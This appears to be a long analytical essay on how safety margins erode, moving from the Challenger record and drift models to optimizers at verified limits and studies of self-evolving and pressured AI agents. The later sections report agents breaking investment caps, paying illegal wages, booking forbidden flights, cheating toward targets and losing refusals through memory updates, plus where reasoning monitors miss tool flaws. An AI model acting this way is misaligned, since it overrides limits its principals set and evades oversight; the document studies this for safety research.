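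### What a clean record proves

People have some reason to become more confident after a near miss. If they don't know how dangerous a practice is, each good outcome is some evidence that the danger is low. The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before the *Challenger* accident show how weak that evidence can be.

Let *p* be the chance of losing the shuttle on any one flight, and suppose for now that *p* stays the same and the flights are independent. The chance of 24 clean flights is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

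(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record was thus compatible with a loss rate of almost 12 percent, or about one flight in nine. For longer runs without a loss, the upper bound on the loss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of flights. It takes 299 flights without a loss to bring the bound below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to bring it below one in a thousand.

Feynman had found that estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand, from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79 percent if the engineers were right and nearly 100 percent if the managers were right, so the flights were weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely should have ended up only 56 percent confident in the managers' estimate.

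Drift makes the record even weaker evidence, because the calculation assumes a constant risk. If the risk is 0.1 percent on the first flight and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each flight, there is still a 74 percent chance that all 24 flights succeed. The 25th flight then carries a risk of 2.5 percent, twice the average of the first 24.

*Hazardous states and accidents*, a post on hazard analysis, explains that an accident requires both a hazardous state and unfavourable conditions, so a system can remain in a hazardous state for years without an accident while conditions are favourable. Counting hazardous states is therefore more informative than counting accidents. On the shuttle, such a count would have included every flight with O-ring damage.

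### Simulations of drift

Several researchers have turned accounts of drift into system dynamics models, sets of equations for quantities that accumulate and feed back on each other. One such model follows Rasmussen's diagram directly and reproduces the "flirting with the margin" that Cook and Rasmussen described. *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* describes another, whose documentation sets out five feedback loops. As engineers learn to prevent common failures, the equipment fails less often and everyone perceives less risk. The regulator then trusts the operator more and lets its own capacity to prevent disasters shrink. Industry standards also change less often and lose relevance as people put the equipment to new uses, while the operator keeps trading safety for productivity.

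In this model a disaster occurs when its likelihood, *L*, exceeds the prevention capacity, *C*, so *C* − *L* acts as a margin. The operator's own level of safety, *O*, has two main influences between disasters. It moves toward the industry standard, *I*, at a rate of (*I* − *O*)/*T*ₛ, and it drifts downward at a rate of *gO*/*T*d, where *g* is the remaining gap in productivity as a share of the target, and the two *T*s are time delays. If *I* and *g* stay fixed, the two rates balance when

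*O* = *I* / (1 + *gT*ₛ/*T*d)

With a productivity gap of 10 percent and equal delays, the operator settles at about 91 percent of the standard. Pressure for output therefore produces a constant shortfall, and safety keeps falling only if the standard itself erodes. The margin can also disappear when the regulator lets prevention capacity shrink. After a disaster, perceived risk jumps and the industry re-evaluates its practices.

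In *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, Lyneis and Madnick (2009) used a simulation to compare ways of preventing this erosion. Their model includes a weak self-preservation loop, in which incidents frighten people into following the rules, fewer incidents follow, and the fear fades. They warn against relying on "single-loop learning", or responding to an incident by enforcing the existing rules. Managers do better if they also ask whether the rules work and why people ignored them, and if they allow enough time for safety tasks. Lyneis and Madnick also describe an earlier model by Rudolph and Repenning, in which the accumulation of interruptions contributed more to disaster than the severity of any single one.

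These simulations show that ordinary pressures and delayed feedback can produce a long quiet period followed by a sudden loss, without anyone intending it. They can't show how common this is, because the modellers built the tendency to trade safety for productivity into the equations. The confidence-trap model also has 43 parameters, so it could probably reproduce many different histories.

### The review of 33 studies

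Research on normalization of deviance extends beyond the shuttle literature, but much of it has the same weakness. For *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases in February 2021 and found 147 papers. They kept 33 on high-risk industries, including 14 on healthcare, and sorted the explanations into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership and a lack of negative consequences. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Risk normalization, in which people become less sensitive to a danger, appeared in only 3 of those 14, but in 8 of the 9 papers on the energy and process industries.

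These figures count how often authors discussed a theme, so they do not estimate how often it contributes to accidents. Twenty-one of the studies used secondary data, and many others were case studies. One person coded the text, and the team did not use a formal tool to rate the studies' quality because such tools do not suit conceptual papers. The team calls its model preliminary and untested. The search included only papers that used the language of normalized deviance or risk, so it could easily have missed studies that looked for drift under another name or found that an organisation had corrected itself.

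A few of the studies are more useful here because they examined ordinary work. Naweed and colleagues observed and interviewed train drivers, and reported that on some journeys drivers routinely ran under continuous cautionary signals. To keep trains moving, the drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted the signals. This is direct evidence that people adapt to warnings, though it doesn't give the resulting accident rate.

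Sedlar and colleagues also cite Dillon and others, who analyzed shuttle missions and found that reports of anomalies declined before both disasters. Dillon's group attributed the decline to normalization rather than to repairs. Confirming this would require checking whether the same faults kept occurring after reports of them stopped.

### A comparison that would settle more

A better test would start with a group of similar organisations, such as all the airlines that flew one type of aircraft. Researchers would collect every revision to their maintenance programmes up to a fixed date and remove anything that revealed what happened afterwards. Coders who did not know which airlines later had accidents would record the size and direction of each change, the evidence for it, and how far the programme had moved in total from the manufacturer's original advice. They would include changes that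 tightened the rules, which histories written after a crash tend to leave out.

The researchers would then match each airline that had an accident with accident-free airlines of similar fleet size, aircraft age and hours flown. Busy airlines have more opportunities to revise their rules and to crash, so without matching, rule changes and crashes could appear related even if neither affects the other. The causal claim would gain support if the accident airlines had loosened their rules further, or on weaker evidence, than the matched airlines. If the matched airlines had loosened theirs just as much, something else must explain the accidents.

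A study comparing organisations that had accidents with others that did not would be difficult but possible. Suppose that 75 percent of the organisations with accidents and 50 percent of the others had a history of large relaxations. By a standard calculation for two independent groups, about 55 organisations in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A study that followed organisations forward in time would need far more, about 2,300 in each group if relaxation raised the chance of an accident over a decade from 1 to 2 percent.

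They could manage with fewer by measuring something that changes before an accident, such as wear on a critical part. On the MD-80, each wear check already measured the play between nut and screw in thousandths of an inch. But Dekker found that technicians never had to record the results or track them over time, and that the manufacturer had shown no interest in seeing them.

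## Predicting what an optimizer does inside a fixed verified envelope

Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals, and NASA tolerated more damage to the O-rings, because people repeatedly decided to relax a standard. Suppose instead that engineers verify an AI controller for a chemical plant and let nobody change its envelope. The controller searches for the most profitable way to run the plant within that envelope. The engineers can predict much of what it will do before they switch it on.

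A safety proof usually relies on an invariant, which *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) defines as a property that holds in every starting state, still holds after every step of the program and excludes a violation. In the plant, the invariant might be that the predicted temperature never exceeds 100 degrees. If the software checks every action against it, the controller cannot cross the modelled limit to meet a deadline, and nobody can waive the limit for the next run the way Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint. The limit also doesn't depend on memory or discipline, so it will still be 100 degrees after ten uneventful years, unlike Cook and Rasmussen's marginal boundary, which can shift.

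Verification therefore removes much of the human side of drift, but the pressure for more output remains.

### Why the best plan often lies on a limit

Suppose the plant's daily profit at temperature *x* is 240*x* − *x*² pounds. Without a limit, the most profitable temperature would be 120 degrees. With a limit of 100, profit is still rising at the limit, so the best permitted temperature is exactly 100. The limit is then an active constraint, meaning that the best permitted plan meets it exactly and leaves no margin. If the profit were 180*x* − *x*², it would peak at 90, and the controller would stop 10 degrees below the limit only because a higher temperature would reduce profit.

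The general rule uses a multiplier, λ, which measures how much extra profit the plant would gain per degree if the limit were slightly higher. For a smooth problem with a single peak, the best plan satisfies

λ ≥ 0, *x* ≤ *L*, λ(*L* − *x*) = 0

Mathematicians call the last condition complementary slackness. The product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so a plan with margin left cannot be the best one if more heat would still pay. In the first plant, λ is 240 − 2 × 100 = 40 pounds a day per degree, and the margin is zero. In the second, the margin is 10 degrees and λ is zero. (If profit has several separate peaks, the best plan may lie inside the limit even though a large relaxation would open up a better one.)

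*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for systems that act over many steps with a budget for expected cost (a measure of unsafe behaviour). If every policy with the highest possible reward would exceed the budget, then the best policies within the budget use all of it. Suppose the budget is 25, a cautious policy has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 15, and an unrestricted policy has an expected reward of 20 and an expected cost of 65. A mixture of four-fifths cautious policy and one-fifth unrestricted policy has an expected reward of 12 and an expected cost of exactly 25, so the cautious policy was not the best one within the budget. The argument assumes that the system can carry out any such mixture. If a neural network can represent only some policies, the best of them within the budget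 may not use all of it.

The workers in Rasmussen's diagram discover easier ways of working by trial and may take years to reach the boundary. An optimizer with a detailed world model can calculate where the limit is and operate there from its first day. This isn't drift, since there is no series of changes, but it may give less warning, because a controller that starts at the limit produces no history of near misses like the shuttle's eroded O-rings. If the real limit is slightly lower than the verified one, the first sign of the error may be an accident.

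### Whether trained systems settle at their limits

The best evidence on how learned optimizers treat a limit comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. In the constrained version, the average cost per run, or "episode", has to stay within a budget. Many methods adjust a multiplier like λ during training. It rises when the cost is over budget, which gives more weight to reducing cost, and falls when the cost is under budget, which shifts weight back to reward. According to *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), if this process settles with a positive multiplier, the cost equals the budget.

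In practice it often doesn't settle there. *CSPO* (2026) illustrates how standard updates can overshoot the limit and oscillate around it, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a feedback controller to reduce the oscillation. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms on a simulated robot that has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Each episode had a cost budget of 25, and they ran each trained policy for 100 episodes:

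| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Four of the algorithms ended up at about twice the budget, and the fifth stayed within it but achieved little. On simulated running and walking tasks with the same budget, SAC-Lagrangian's average cost ranged from 1.6 to 308.

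Other results are better. The method in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) met the average-cost budget in all six settings. In *TraCeS* (2025), training costs converged below a threshold of 25, although the system had to learn the constraint from labels on whole episodes. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods on eight simulated tasks and found that none was best on all eight.

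Complementary slackness therefore predicts where a perfect optimizer would end up, but current training methods are imperfect and can miss on either side. Better methods may well come closer to the limit, because some researchers regard unused room below it as waste. Fan and colleagues observe that standard methods often settle inside the limit, and they designed an algorithm that deliberately raises the constrained quantity toward the limit whenever it is below. On a navigation task, the algorithm earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and tracked the limit more closely.

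These budgets are also much weaker than a verified envelope because they limit average cost and do not block any particular action. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. In their three navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

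### When the declared limit is slightly wrong

A verified controller running at exactly 100 degrees is safe if the real limit is 100 or higher. Suppose 100 is the engineers' best estimate of that limit, and the error in the world model follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The real limit is then as likely to be below 100 as above it. If the controller runs at 94 degrees, three standard deviations below the estimate, the chance that it is past the real limit is about 0.13 percent. The 6-degree gap is a back-off, a deliberate distance between the limit given to an optimizer and the limit believed to be real.

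The risk grows quickly if a plan has several active constraints. With five limits whose errors are independent, the chance of having crossed at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, where *p* is the chance for each:

| Operating point | Back-off | Chance of being past one real limit | Chance of being past at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 98 | 2 | 16% | 58% |
| 96 | 4 | 2.3% | 11% |
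| 94 | 6 | 0.13% | 0.7% |

The errors may not be independent. If all five estimates come from one faulty sensor, they may be wrong together, and the chance of at least one breach at 100 degrees could be as low as 50 percent. Dividing back-off among several components is a separate problem.

These figures describe the engineers' uncertainty about a fixed limit, so the 50 percent risk doesn't recur each day. Either the real limit is above 100 and the plant can stay where it is, or the plant is already past it. People who aim for 100 but usually run at 90 have some protection if the manual is wrong, and an optimizer removes that protection even though nobody decided to give it up.

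### Why a wide search finds the model's mistakes

The more plans an optimizer compares, the more likely it is to find an unsafe one that the world model predicts is safe. Suppose fast plans heat the vessel to 103 degrees, and the real limit is 100. The model predicts each plan's temperature with an independent error, again with a standard deviation of 2. A single fast plan has a 6.7 percent chance of appearing to stay within the limit. The chance that at least one appears safe is 50 percent among ten such plans and 99.9 percent among a hundred. If fast plans earn more than slow ones, the optimizer will choose one whose temperature the model has underestimated.

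A back-off of 6 degrees cuts the chance that a single fast plan passes to about 3 in a million. That is low enough for a hundred plans, but in a search through a million, the chance that at least one passes is 97 percent. Real plans resemble one another and share many errors, so a million of them amount to fewer than a million independent chances. Even so, a back-off large enough for checking one proposed plan may be too small for an optimizer that generates its own.

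*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same tendency in learned world models and warns that errors can accumulate when a model predicts many steps ahead. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the total error after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the model is instead 0.2 degrees too low at every step, the total error is 20 degrees. The survey concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a system is safe, because safety also depends on which predictions the planner acts on.

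A verifier that uses the same world model won't catch these mistakes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there. A proof that the robot avoids collisions in the model would be valid, but the robot could still hit a forklift. The proof depends on the model matching the deployed system and cannot establish that it does, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* also points out.

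*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that experience may not correct an agent's world model. It studies agents whose world model cannot represent the true environment, however they adjust it. Such an agent learns from data that its own actions produce and picks the model that fits those data best. If those actions are also the best ones according to that model, the agent has no reason to change, and its behaviour can be stable but unsafe. The main examples are language models that flatter users because their world models do not distinguish approval from accuracy. The paper tests the theory's predictions on six families of language models.

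Applying this to a verified controller is a plausible inference. A plant that runs at 94 degrees every day produces data about 94 degrees, and that data may fit a model with a real limit of 95 as well as it fits one with a real limit of 100. The engineers would then learn almost nothing about the limit from thousands of uneventful days.

Raising the penalty for accidents may not help either. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* includes a one-step problem in which the part of the model that predicts cost fails to detect that an action is unsafe. The penalty multiplier grows without bound, but the policy stays unsafe because the model's predictions don't indicate how to reduce the cost.

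### Variables missing from the specification

A safety specification can also leave something out even when the world model is accurate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an optimizer whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. In the paper's model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people are better off with more of each. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lower bound. The optimizer's objective increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

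Their first theorem is that if the optimization converges, every ignored attribute ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above that bound, the optimizer could raise its score by reducing that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that counts.

This need not be a disaster, since the lower bound may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. It assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of welfare, however low, optimization will eventually take people below it if the lower bound of an ignored attribute is low enough.

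Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which gives a welfare of 16. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement, and raises them together, welfare climbs to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. It then declines to about 14 as diversity and well-being fall to zero. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the system was working.

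The theorems are about objectives, and a safety specification is a set of constraints, but the theorems also apply to a variable that appears in neither the objective nor the specification if making that variable worse improves the objective. Suppose the plant's specification limits temperature and pressure but not corrosion, and a cheaper feedstock corrodes the vessel. The controller will use the cheaper feedstock because the corrosion neither lowers its objective nor violates the specification. If corrosion were unrelated to profit, maximizing profit would not tend to increase it.

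This is drift inside a fixed envelope. Each day's plan passes verification, the temperature stays at 94, and no one relaxes a standard, but the real limit falls from 100 to 99 to 98 as the vessel wall thins.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the related danger that a measurable proxy for harm may track people's judgements well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a system optimizes against it. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to optimize them further. This removes the incentive to maximize the specification, but the pressure to increase profit still affects whatever the specification omits.

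Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two ways to avoid the decline. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the stated objective is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a full list of those attributes. The other is for people to revise the objective regularly so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. Their guarantee for this method holds only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. If the system can waste resources, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately. Regular revision also conflicts with keeping the envelope fixed, and it raises the question of who may change the envelope.

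### From a daily guarantee to a yearly one

When a proof covers only a limited period, the risks of successive periods accumulate, as in the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues. If the risk of a violation is 0.1 percent per day, the chance of at least one violation in a year is about 31 percent. To keep the yearly risk below 1 percent, the daily risk must be below about 1 in 36,000.

This calculation assumes that a new guarantee is available every morning, but an optimizer can easily make that untrue. Consider a controller that manages a power grid with a large battery and has a proof covering the period until midnight. Stored energy earns money if sold before then and counts for nothing afterward, so the most profitable plan sells all of it. That plan meets the day's specification, but if the next morning is windless, there may be no plan that meets the next day's specification.

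The specification must therefore also restrict how each day ends. It might require the battery to be at least 40 percent full at midnight, provided the engineers can prove that the controller can get safely through any day that starts that way and have the battery at least 40 percent full again by the next midnight. The guarantee for each day then extends to the next. The new requirement will probably also become an active constraint, with the battery at exactly 40 percent every midnight. If 40 percent is slightly too low, the grid will start every day with slightly too little stored energy.

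*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems with a safety budget. Its method keeps the system within a "persistent safety set", made up of states paired with enough remaining budget to continue. When actions have predictable outcomes, subtracting the amount used from the budget is enough to confirm that the system is still in the set. When outcomes are random, subtraction no longer guarantees this. The method can still keep expected total use within the budget, but an individual run may exceed it.

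### How verification can keep its margin

Advocates of verification have a good answer to the problem of an optimizer running at its limit, which is to set the limit lower. If the engineers set it at 94 degrees, the optimizer will run at 94, but it cannot use the 6-degree margin above that, however long it searches.

In the example plant, the back-off reduces daily profit by about 2 percent, from £14,000 to £13,724, which seems a small loss for cutting the risk from 50 percent to 0.13 percent. But it also raises λ from £40 to £52 per degree. The optimizer's output thus shows the owners exactly how much they would gain by relaxing the limit, and they may want to act on that information.

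Experiments with back-off in reinforcement learning have had mixed results. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with internal cost targets of 10 or 5 and judged them against the real budget of 25. With these stricter targets, SAC-Lagrangian kept the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within budget on two running and hopping tasks, though they tried only one training run per setting. They also tested four families of stricter constraints in navigation among many hazards. Reward collapsed toward zero before the worst episodes came within budget, possibly because the robot had to pass through places with hazards. Back-off only works if there is something useful to do further from the limit. The training method also affects how much back-off is needed. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), stronger regularization,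 which stabilizes training, required a stricter cost threshold.

A proof that has to hold for a whole set of models, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggested, also provides back-off. The optimizer will run at the limit of the most pessimistic model, which leaves a margin to the real limit if reality is less pessimistic. Delgrange suggests building on safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it is better under every model consistent with the data. In the warehouse, some of those models would have forklifts in the shortcut, so the robot would have to stay out until it had more evidence. Delgrange acknowledges that existing versions need a lot of data and do not scale to general settings. The approach also fails if the true environment is outside the set, the situation Xu and colleagues analyse.

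Checks during operation can catch some of what the proof missed. In the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, Dalrymple proposed putting a fast verifier inside the controller to check situations as they arise when there are too many to check in advance. For systems with a total budget, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates a limit for each action from the budget and time that remain. With 10 units left and five steps to go, an even split would allow 2 units per step. The limit blocks a single dangerous action that an average would hide, but the check still relies on an estimate of how much of the budget each action will use, and it cannot monitor a variable that nobody measures.

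If a check fails, a backup policy takes over. Dalrymple wanted a backup whose guarantees hold in a wider range of situations, even though it performs less well. The backup also takes time to work. If the plant can heat up by half a degree per minute, and detecting a fault and starting cooling takes four minutes, the temperature can rise by 2 degrees before the backup has any effect. A controller at 94 degrees would reach 96, where the chance of being past the real limit is 2.3 percent instead of 0.13 percent. The engineers would have to lower the controller's limit to 92 to bring that chance back to 0.13 percent.

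## Checking AI agents that change themselves after deployment

The verified plant controller always runs the same program, but some AI agents change after deployment. An agent here is a language model that acts through software, for example by editing files, sending emails or making payments. A self-evolving agent also revises itself between tasks to do better on later ones. Each revision is usually small, and the agent keeps it because it seemed to help. Experiments on such agents are the closest thing to a test of drift in AI.

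### The four parts an agent can change

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four parts of an agent that the agent itself can change. It can retrain its model weights, the numbers inside the language model, on problems it has made up. It can add notes on past tasks to its memory and read them before later tasks. It can write or download software tools and reuse them. And it can rearrange its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows. Designers choose the update rule to improve performance, so a loss of safety goes uncorrected unless the feedback happens to measure it.

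To test changes in weights, Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps by having each one alternate between proposing coding problems and solving them. Every 10 steps, they measured how often each model responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests. Safety declined gradually over the run. They found the same pattern in models whose self-generated training data contained nothing openly harmful. For one of these models, a short round of safety training afterwards raised the rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

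Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent worked on a set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it learned. With those strategies in memory, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, although its weights were the same. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, because the agent neither refused nor produced such code for about a quarter of the requests. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

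Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service simulation for 100 rounds and gave the agent ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Ten queries in one simulation are weak evidence about when such changes happen, but the rewarded shortcut became normal practice, much as starting surgery without a free bed did in Cook and Rasmussen's hospital.

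In the workflow experiment, an optimizer spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for coding, and the share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The change looked harmless, since the new workflow only generated three answers and combined them into one. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request does more harm. In the tool tests, agents often wrote a program for an innocent task and later reused it where its security flaws mattered, or without the necessary checks. Across eight models, 65.5 percent of these tests ended unsafely.

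A memory also makes the model's input longer, which might weaken its safety training by itself. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, checked this. They let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, and all seven of the models they tested became less safe. For five of them, they then replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web-browsing tasks that each agent carried out:

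| Model | Before | With experience | With extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which an agent switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, and concluded that the agent had mostly learned from its memories how to complete tasks, not when to stop. Each memory was harmless, but retrieving more of them made the agent less safe. When the researchers added records of refused requests, the agents did less harm but also began to refuse harmless requests.

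### SEABench

An agent may act differently each time it gets the same task, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which failures the updates caused. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each evolving agent with a copy that could not change itself. Both worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, finances and health records. The weights stayed fixed, and in each run the evolving agent could change only one part of its setup: its standing instructions, its memory or its tools.

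The benchmark has 48 task sequences, one for every combination of these three parts, four areas of work and four kinds of harm (privacy violations, carrying information into the wrong context, made-up facts and weakened safeguards). Each sequence starts with five ordinary tasks, and the agent receives feedback on whether it completed each task but not on safety. The researchers then switch off evolution and give both agents five safety tests. If only the evolved agent fails a test, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how far an earlier update explains the failure, and only failures rated 4 or higher count.

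In one case, an agent had learned to put complete insurance identifiers in all its administrative output. A later test prompt asked for a casual note to a friend about being late for dinner, and explicitly asked for bank account details and insurance numbers. The agent included them, but the copy that had not changed itself did not. The update weakened the agent's resistance to a bad request rather than causing it to leak the details unprompted.

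Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9 percent, and the unchanged copies failed none. The failure rate was 60.8 percent for Kimi, 40.8 percent for Grok and 30.0 percent for Luna. Evolution also made the agents more useful, raising task completion on the same tests from 35.7 to 47.2 percent.

These rates do not measure how common such failures are, because the researchers went looking for the failures. They started with tests that the unchanged copy had passed, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for a version that only the evolved agent would fail. A search like this finds failures even if evolution has no effect. Suppose each agent fails at random a quarter of the time. The chance that only the evolved one fails a given version is 0.25 × 0.75, or 19 percent, and the chance that this happens at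 least once in six independent versions is 71 percent. The judge, a language model, should reject many of these coincidences but can make mistakes.

Across every version tried, including the discarded ones, the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 percent) and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24 percent). Only the evolving agent failed on 514 versions, and only the copy failed on 242. If evolution made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. The evidence is weaker than 3,435 independent attempts would provide, because the versions are rewrites of one another, and the search was still aimed at failures. Even so, this increase of about a third is a better guide to the effect than 44 percent against zero.

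Das and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch the failures by reading the model's reasoning before it answered. A language model labelled the risks in each reasoning trace, a statistical classifier flagged suspicious traces, and the same language model then checked whether the risk was still part of the plan. On Kimi's traces the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked much less well for tools:

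| What the agent could change | Safety tests failed (all three models) | Harmful outputs stopped (Kimi only) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 38.8% | 90.0% |
| Memory | 37.1% | 88.9% |
| Tools | 55.8% | 54.8% |

A flaw in a tool's code may not appear in the reasoning of the model that calls the tool. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive data only when asked to. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. If 1 percent of outputs were harmful and the monitor performed as well as it did in testing, only about one flag in 15 would be correct. The monitor was tried on only one model because Grok's developer encrypts that model's reasoning and Luna provides only summaries.

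### Agents under performance pressure

Other researchers have left the agent unchanged and made its target harder to reach. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) has the clearest design. Its agents made decisions over 30 periods and remembered earlier ones. The target rose every ten periods for one group and stayed at its initial level for a matched control group.

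In an investment task, agents had a cap on how much of a risky asset they could hold. All eight models stayed within it for the first ten periods. The target then rose above what any permitted trade could achieve, and on average 87.5 percent of decisions broke the cap in the next ten periods and 84.0 percent in the last ten. In a wage-setting task, the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320, and five of the eight models paid illegal wages. The control groups broke neither limit. In a third task, on pricing, higher targets made no difference for seven of the eight models.

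A separate test of single decisions gave all eight models an investment target without asking for any violation. One model exceeded the cap in 92 percent of cases, another in 94 percent, and two more in over 30 percent. When a user openly asked for the violation, all eight models refused, so a safety test consisting only of improper requests would have missed the problem.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found a smaller effect in older models. Moving from low to high pressure reduced the share of constraints that GPT-4o satisfied from 71 to 55 percent, while its task success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of constraints satisfied fell from 69 to 47 percent. In one example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It found that every train would arrive too late and booked a flight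 "as an exception".

Agents under pressure can also exceed a shared limit through actions that are individually allowed. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company in which five service agents could each compensate the same customer. Together, the agents exceeded the company's cap in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. Under strong pressure, they made larger payments and checked past payments less often. After the workflow's controls were changed, the agents stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs.

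Some models resist pressure to cheat much better than others. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents 40 scenarios in which cheating would help them reach a performance target. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in none of 80 runs, and Grok 4.20 cheated in 62.8 percent of its runs. The study had no condition without pressure, so these figures compare models but do not measure how much pressure increases cheating.

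The kind of pressure also matters. *GAIN* (2026) found that a personal incentive made people depart from a norm more often (20.1 percent of the time, up from 10.9 percent) but made language models depart from it less often. Under pressure, GPT-5 more often passed the decision to a human. Rasmussen's workers drifted partly to save themselves effort, and current models may lack a close equivalent of that motive. They seem to respond instead to the target in their assigned task.

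### How closely this matches Rasmussen's mechanism

The experiments on self-evolving agents contain two parts of Rasmussen's mechanism. The agent gets a local reward, such as a completed task or a high rating, and it keeps the changes that earned it. As in his diagram, it can drift toward the boundary without anyone aiming for it. SEABench's agents never saw their safety scores, so they knew even less about the boundary than Rasmussen's workers, who had a belief about where it was.

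The way failure develops varies more across the studies. Self-training produced a gradual decline, which regular measurement can catch early. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, harmful behaviour rose soon after the agents began using their memories and then levelled off, and in the refund simulation it appeared all at once. The investment agents broke the cap as soon as they could no longer meet the target legally, which looks more like one decision to override a limit than a series of small steps. Ling and colleagues raised the target in large jumps, so their results don't show whether a slow increase would erode compliance gradually.

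Drift also involves changes that someone accepts when they are made. Here acceptance was mostly automatic and depended on whether the update helped with a task. A reviewer who checked each update for safety might have rejected the rule about insurance identifiers, but probably not the workflow that combined three answers.

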